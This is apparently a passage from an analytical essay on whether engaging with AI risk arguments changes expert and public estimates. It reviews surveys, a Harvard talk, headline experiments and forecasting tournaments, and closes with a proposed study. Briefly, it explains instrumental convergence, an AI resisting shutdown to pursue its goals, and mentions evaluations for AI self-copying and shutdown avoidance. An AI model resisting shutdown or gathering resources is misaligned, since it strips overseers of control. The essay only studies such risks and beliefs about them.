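AI researchers are a better test than the public, because they could easily follow the arguments if they wanted to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them, about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed, what they knew about AI safety and what they thought of it. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but he also invited about 100 doctoral students, some acquaintances, and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his work. Participants needed only a year of relevant professional experience to qualify as experts.

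One of the terms Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both do better if they kept running and got more computing power, so each would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody had given it a hostile goal. Many AI risk arguments depend on this idea.

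The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. This is a mistake. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, 63% had at most heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so must have known a little. Here are the figures for several terms, the last two of which come from ordinary machine learning:

| Term | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
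| AI alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people want) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% |
| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the fewest errors on known examples) | 43% |

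Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, with a correlation of −0.23. The two measures share about 5% of their variation. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. Among experts familiar with the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other experts. But only about 26 experts were familiar with the term, so the 15% is about four people.

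Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His results by occupation suggest another explanation. Each figure is an average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
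| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and they are far more worried than everyone else. The averages in their column are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that it describes only seven people. Even so, they could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. If they make up 8% of the sample and rate their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 out of 4, while everyone else averages about 1, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference among the other experts. This calculation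 is rough because it guesses at the ratings, but it shows that the correlation may reveal little about ordinary AI researchers.

Learning the arguments may have made the safety researchers worried, or they may have learned the arguments because they were already worried. Researchers who found the first arguments weak had no reason to learn the vocabulary, like the people Trammell describes, who drop out after each round. This selection effect would produce Field's correlation even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind. Likewise, his finding that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning doesn't show that knowing less about it makes people worry.

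Whether experts know a term is also a poor measure of whether they know the argument. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only about 37% knew even a little about the term. Experts can also think the risks are overstated and still take them seriously. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, for example, might well think that people who say 50% are exaggerating. Among the experts, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

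The 2023 AI Impacts survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys analyse the risk carefully, and respondents were not asked to justify their predictions. His doubt applies equally to high and low estimates.

### What happened when experts read about the danger

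Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts and had them rate nine statements about AI before and after reading it. One, by Stuart Russell, was about the problem of controlling AI. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mostly about the dangers of other technologies. A third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

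Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts didn't raise concern any more than the WIRED article did. Readers liked Russell's text best.

This is weak evidence that the arguments have no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. The reading took less than five minutes, far less than forecasters in other studies have spent on the question. A third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, but the other two-thirds knew more about it and may already have taken the main argument into account.

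Field suggests that experts may have been defensive, and that the lack of change supports his view that there are two settled world views, one of AI as a tool that people control and one of AI as an agent that they can't. But if scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, as he also claims, supplying the missing arguments should have reduced it. Unfamiliarity and defensiveness may both contribute, but anyone who switches between them to suit each result can count every result as support, much as the witch courts that Spee complained about could count any behaviour as evidence of guilt.

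Some readers gave reasons for being unconvinced. One complained that the text offered only dramatic storytelling and no evidence. Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because by that reasoning the parts on a computer chip would eventually be smaller than physics allows. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which makes that objection look weaker, but the reader who raised it was engaging with the argument rather than avoiding it.

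### Telling ignorance, refusal and fear apart

Unfamiliarity counts as avoidance only if a person knows that the information exists and declines it. In Field's sample, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, and fear is not a plausible reason. Researchers specialise, and most know little about most of their own field. Specialisation, rather than avoidance, may also explain why 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

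Refusals are harder to find, and the ones on record are mostly refusals to answer surveys. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 86% did not take part. Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought they took the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, never replied to her invitation, and told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Neither mentioned fear. People may not admit to fear, or even notice it, but Mitchell's reason is so ordinary that it probably applies to thousands of the others who did not take part.

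Field's experiment comes a little closer to showing people refuse AI risk material, because 24 of his 111 experts did not get past the point where he asked them to read a passage about AI safety. They may have dreaded the passage, but they may also have been bored, busy, or annoyed at being asked to read during a survey. If dread was the reason, more experts should have left on seeing Aschenbrenner's scenario than on seeing the WIRED article.

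Very low estimates are also hard to explain by dread. On the square root curve from earlier, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% would lose 0.09 in comfort, on average, by learning the truth. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would lose only 0.0005. If she sincerely believes her estimate, she expects the arguments to be wrong and has almost nothing to fear from reading them. Dread is a better explanation for people who, like Masley, suspect that the arguments are good than for people who are confident that they are bad.

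The other theories can more easily explain why someone with a low estimate of AI risk would avoid the arguments out of dread. In information-gap theory, a person may avoid a subject because it is unpleasant to think about, even if she considers the danger remote. In the optimal expectations model, her low estimate is itself the comfortable belief she is protecting. But either explanation requires independent evidence that she is avoiding the subject, since her low estimate could equally come from judging the arguments to be poor.

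The investor studies suggest how a researcher could look for signs of avoidance. The researcher would ask people for their risk estimates, then offer them a free five-minute article, telling some that it argues AI is more dangerous than most people think and others that it argues the opposite. People who lack time or interest should turn down the two articles about equally often, while people protecting their mood should turn down the alarming one more often than the reassuring one. A sceptic who distrusts the worried side might do the same, so the researcher would also need to vary who wrote the article and include a frightening subject on which the sceptic has no opinion to defend.

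## Whether engaging with AI risk arguments raises estimates

If people give low estimates of AI risk because they have avoided the arguments for it, hearing those arguments should raise their estimates. Researchers have tested this with the audience of a public talk, thousands of people shown headlines, and forecasters who debated the question for months. Newcomers who hear a short case for worry usually become a little more worried, but sceptics who have studied the case at length have hardly changed their estimates.

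### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin of the physics department then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

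*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's estimates of AI risk before and after the event. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They answered anonymously by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate, counting each range as its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is one step on the scale. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

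| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The top row is what we would expect if unfamiliarity keeps estimates low. But people who knew little about the arguments did not arrive with lower estimates than people who knew a lot, and after the event they gave higher ones (the correlation between familiarity and post-event estimates was −0.25). This may be because a first hearing makes a strong impression that later fades, or because people who know the arguments well also know the replies. Perhaps only unusually worried newcomers come to a talk like this, which would hide any effect that earlier reading had on the other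 attendees.

Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard beforehand. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed might well have concluded that she had known very little before, which alone could produce part of the pattern. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people.

The study has no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The larger problem is that everyone chose to attend. People who can't bear to think about AI catastrophe are unlikely to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so the study includes few of the people the avoidance explanation is about.

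### Headlines, articles and videos

Experiments that randomly assign which material people see avoid this problem. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw the headlines and opening lines of five news stories that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

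The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the scale's length. That rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

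Headlines do move people, then, but not far. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points, although the third experiment did not clearly confirm this. A headline about extinction contains no evidence about biased hiring software, so some of the change may be a darker view of AI in general. (Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing van Erven's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does.)

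An older, cruder study found a larger change. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes surveys that Alexia Georgiadis carried out for the group, which exists partly to warn the public about existential risks. In 2023, 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about the threat from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis had no control group and did not check whether the rise lasted. When the Observatory asked people to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction, more than 90% named nothing to do with AI, so most of them had probably never considered the danger.

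Answers to such questions also depend heavily on how the researcher asks them. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff too. If the format of a question can matter that much, a seven-point rise after a video may be weak evidence of what people believe.

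### A tournament with money for changing minds

Reading five headlines gives someone little exposure to the arguments. In 2022 the same institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a much longer test called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 people spent about four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts on one of the threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another. Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

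Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked mostly for evidence that they were right, because longer-range forecasts carried less risk of embarrassment. If so, this habit could have entrenched high estimates as easily as low ones. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

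When discussing the results, several participants suggested a more mundane explanation, that forecasters may have engaged little with one another's arguments. One said that other people's notes were often hasty and hard to read, and that feedback on his own usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. His team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. By one reader's count, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little for even a clever person to absorb them.

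### Eighty hours of argument

The institute tested that objection in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. It matched them with 11 people expected to say more than 10%, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

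The sceptics were asked to begin with Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other readings chosen by Open Philanthropy's staff. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. Between calls, they argued on a private forum. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

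| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting one who was only correcting a typing error, and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six gave a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. They said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

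At the end, each side listed the best arguments on both sides, and the sceptics' account of the case for worry mostly matched what the concerned group said. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach, but they still count the result as moderate evidence that the disagreement isn't due to a lack of engagement. That seems fair, since the 11 sceptics had read the arguments, questioned the experts and could repeat the case for worry, and their median estimate was about one in 800.

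Another commenter in the same discussion made the stronger claim that if an argument about the future fails to persuade clever people with a good record of prediction, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that superforecasters would lose little by admitting to a 2% or 3% risk, whereas people who have devoted themselves to preventing an AI catastrophe have a strong motive to think one likely. His point about motives is reasonable, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasting the effects of a new technology over 80 years.

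It is also normal for opponents who work together to change their beliefs only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various fields who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

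Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would worry more if this were found, and the concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without such a finding. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

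By the rule Carlsmith uses, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should think there is at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%. Small changes in a very low estimate are therefore to be expected, and they don't show that the person is refusing to listen.

Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They differed on what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that anything could kill everyone. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put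 more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

Over a longer period the two sides were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. The median concerned participant gave 40%. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one said that for people like him "a 1% risk is a high risk". A group with a median estimate of 30% doesn't seem to be protecting itself from an unpleasant thought, though its members could still find it comforting to place most of the risk after their own lifetimes.

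### How the forecasts have fared

All these estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported in September 2025 on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by then. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

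Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens arguments that rely on their general record of accuracy. It casts less doubt on their estimates of extinction, because the later project showed that the pace of progress was only part of the disagreement. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Someone who is now certain of that assumption should therefore expect a superforecaster of 2022 to say about 1%, four or five times the original estimate but still well below what the experts said.

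Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy showed no relation to how dangerous they thought AI was, so the results so far don't show which side to believe about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a newer panel in May and June 2026. Its median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is fast enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe of that size at 12%, without any assumption about speed. Neither of the newer figures is higher, despite four years of rapid progress, but the newer panel answered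 slightly different questions and draws on a different mix of scientists, business leaders, policy researchers and economists.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a loss of that size is far less severe than extinction.

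Superforecasters on the panels did change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On a scale whose maximum of 10 means an impact as momentous as the rise of humans, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points to 7.89, an increase about twice as large as the experts'. No one had organised months of debate to persuade them, so they were presumably responding to events, as the sceptics in the earlier project had said they would. However, a higher rating does not necessarily mean they expected more harm, and about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

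### Who reads and who gives up

The Harvard audience arrived with a median estimate of 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. People who are already worried go to talks and buy books about the danger, and Trammell pointed out that those who find the first arguments weak drop out. The combined effect can be large.

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 put the risk at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%. Half of the worried people and a tenth of the others start a book about AI risk. The book changes no one's estimate, and three quarters of its unworried readers find it unconvincing and give up.

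| | People | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never start the book | 820 | 9% |
| Start it | 180 | 24% |
| Finish it | 120 | 34% |

People who finish the book are nearly four times as worried as those who never open it, although it changed nobody's mind.

The tournament's experts may have been selected in a similar way. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. People who spend time with others who share a worry will hear the arguments for it more often than the replies. That would also help explain why the most worried participants overestimated how worried the rest were.

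Selection can hide an argument's effect as well as create the appearance of one. The institute chose its 11 sceptics partly because they had given estimates below 1% in the tournament, where they had already spent months on the subject. Anyone whose estimate rose from 0.5% to 5% during the tournament would not have qualified. More generally, a sceptic who reads the arguments and finds them convincing stops being a sceptic, as Bengio did, so it is true almost by definition that well-informed sceptics remain unconvinced. The project shows that people can understand the case for worry and still give very low estimates, but it can't show how many people with low estimates would keep them after studying the case for 80 hours.

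### The evidence, the speaker or the audience

Estimates may rise after a talk for reasons other than the arguments. Soares is a practised speaker, and a persuasive person can raise estimates with a weak case. People who have just listened to an hour about extinction may also feel that giving a low number would be rude or naive. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove.

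They argue that people were really updating their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Greater confidence is poor evidence for this, since a good performance or being surrounded by people who agree would increase it too. In the Observatory's study, videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The videos included one of Elon Musk and one about a warning from Stephen Hawking, so the two men's fame may explain part of the difference.

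*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* gives another hint that the source of an argument matters. In the experiment, people debated online with either a human or GPT-4, without being told which. Those who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who believed they had debated a human. This is only a correlation. People may give way more easily to a machine, or, after changing their minds, they may prefer to think a machine persuaded them.

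If the arguments themselves raise people's estimates, a plain text by an unnamed author should raise them about as much as a talk does, and a good reply should partly lower them again. If the rise depends on the speaker, it should be smaller when a less engaging speaker makes the same points. If people give higher estimates out of politeness, the rise should disappear when a stranger asks the same question in another survey. In Field's reading experiment, alarming passages moved AI researchers no more than a news article did. This suggests that short texts alone do little, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

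Relying on other people's judgment can also be sensible. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is more likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence than because they would conform, though an observer would see the same shift in either case.

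### An experiment that would separate them

The last section ended by using an offer of alarming and reassuring articles to show why people refuse evidence. Measuring how refusal affects their estimates of AI risk requires a larger experiment, and none of the studies above comes close to that.

A researcher would recruit several thousand people for a survey about the future in general, so that interest in AI did not affect who took part. She would ask them to estimate several risks, some in percentages and some in odds. She would then offer each person money to spend two hours on a text, telling them its subject before they decided. The subject (AI risk or something unrelated) and the payment ($5 or $50) would both be assigned at random. She would record who refused and what reason they gave.

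The AI text would have to be balanced, because a rise in estimates after one-sided evidence would be hard to interpret. Sceptics and worried researchers could each write their own case and a reply to the other's, and half of the readers would get the sceptics' case first. Some readers would see the names of well-known authors, others would see no names, and some would watch a good speaker present the same points. Comparing the estimates of these groups would show how much the messenger matters.

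Six months later, a different organisation would survey everyone again, including the people who had refused, and ask for their estimates without mentioning the text. By then, few people should feel obliged to please the first researcher. If an initial rise had disappeared, the reason would still be unclear, because people also forget good arguments, particularly unwelcome ones. The second survey should therefore test what readers remember. If they can still explain the case for worry but have gone back to their old estimates, the arguments probably didn't cause the rise.

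The two payments would show whether reluctant people are the ones whom the arguments would change most. Here are two invented sets of results, each giving the average estimate after six months for everyone who received an offer, whether or not they accepted it:

| Offer | Read the AI text | Average estimate, result A | Average estimate, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text, either payment | 0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
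| AI text for $5 | 40% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| AI text for $50 | 80% | 9.6% | 11.2% |

The $5 offer raises the group's average estimate by 1.2 points. Only 40% of the group read the text, so it must have raised those readers' estimates by 3 points on average. The $50 offer persuades another 40% to read it. In result A, these additional readers add only 0.4 points to the group's average, so the text raised their estimates by about 1 point. In result B, they add 2 points, so it raised their estimates by about 5. If avoidance keeps estimates low, we should see result B, because the people who will read the text for $50 but not for $5 should be the ones whose estimates it raises most. Result A would mean that avoiding the text had done little to keep their estimates low.

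This calculation assumes that anyone who would read the text for $5 would also read it for $50, and that a larger payment doesn't itself change what people say about AI. The comparison group's two payments would help check the second assumption. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by 20 points, the experiment would also need about 4,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 1.2-point difference, and more to tell result A from result B with confidence.

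Result B would not show that the reluctant readers had been afraid rather than bored, although their reasons for refusing would help to distinguish the two. The experiment would also give no direct evidence about the fifth of people who refuse even $50. In Malawi, about a fifth of those with vouchers also stayed away, and the most frightened people are likely to be among the refusers in both cases.
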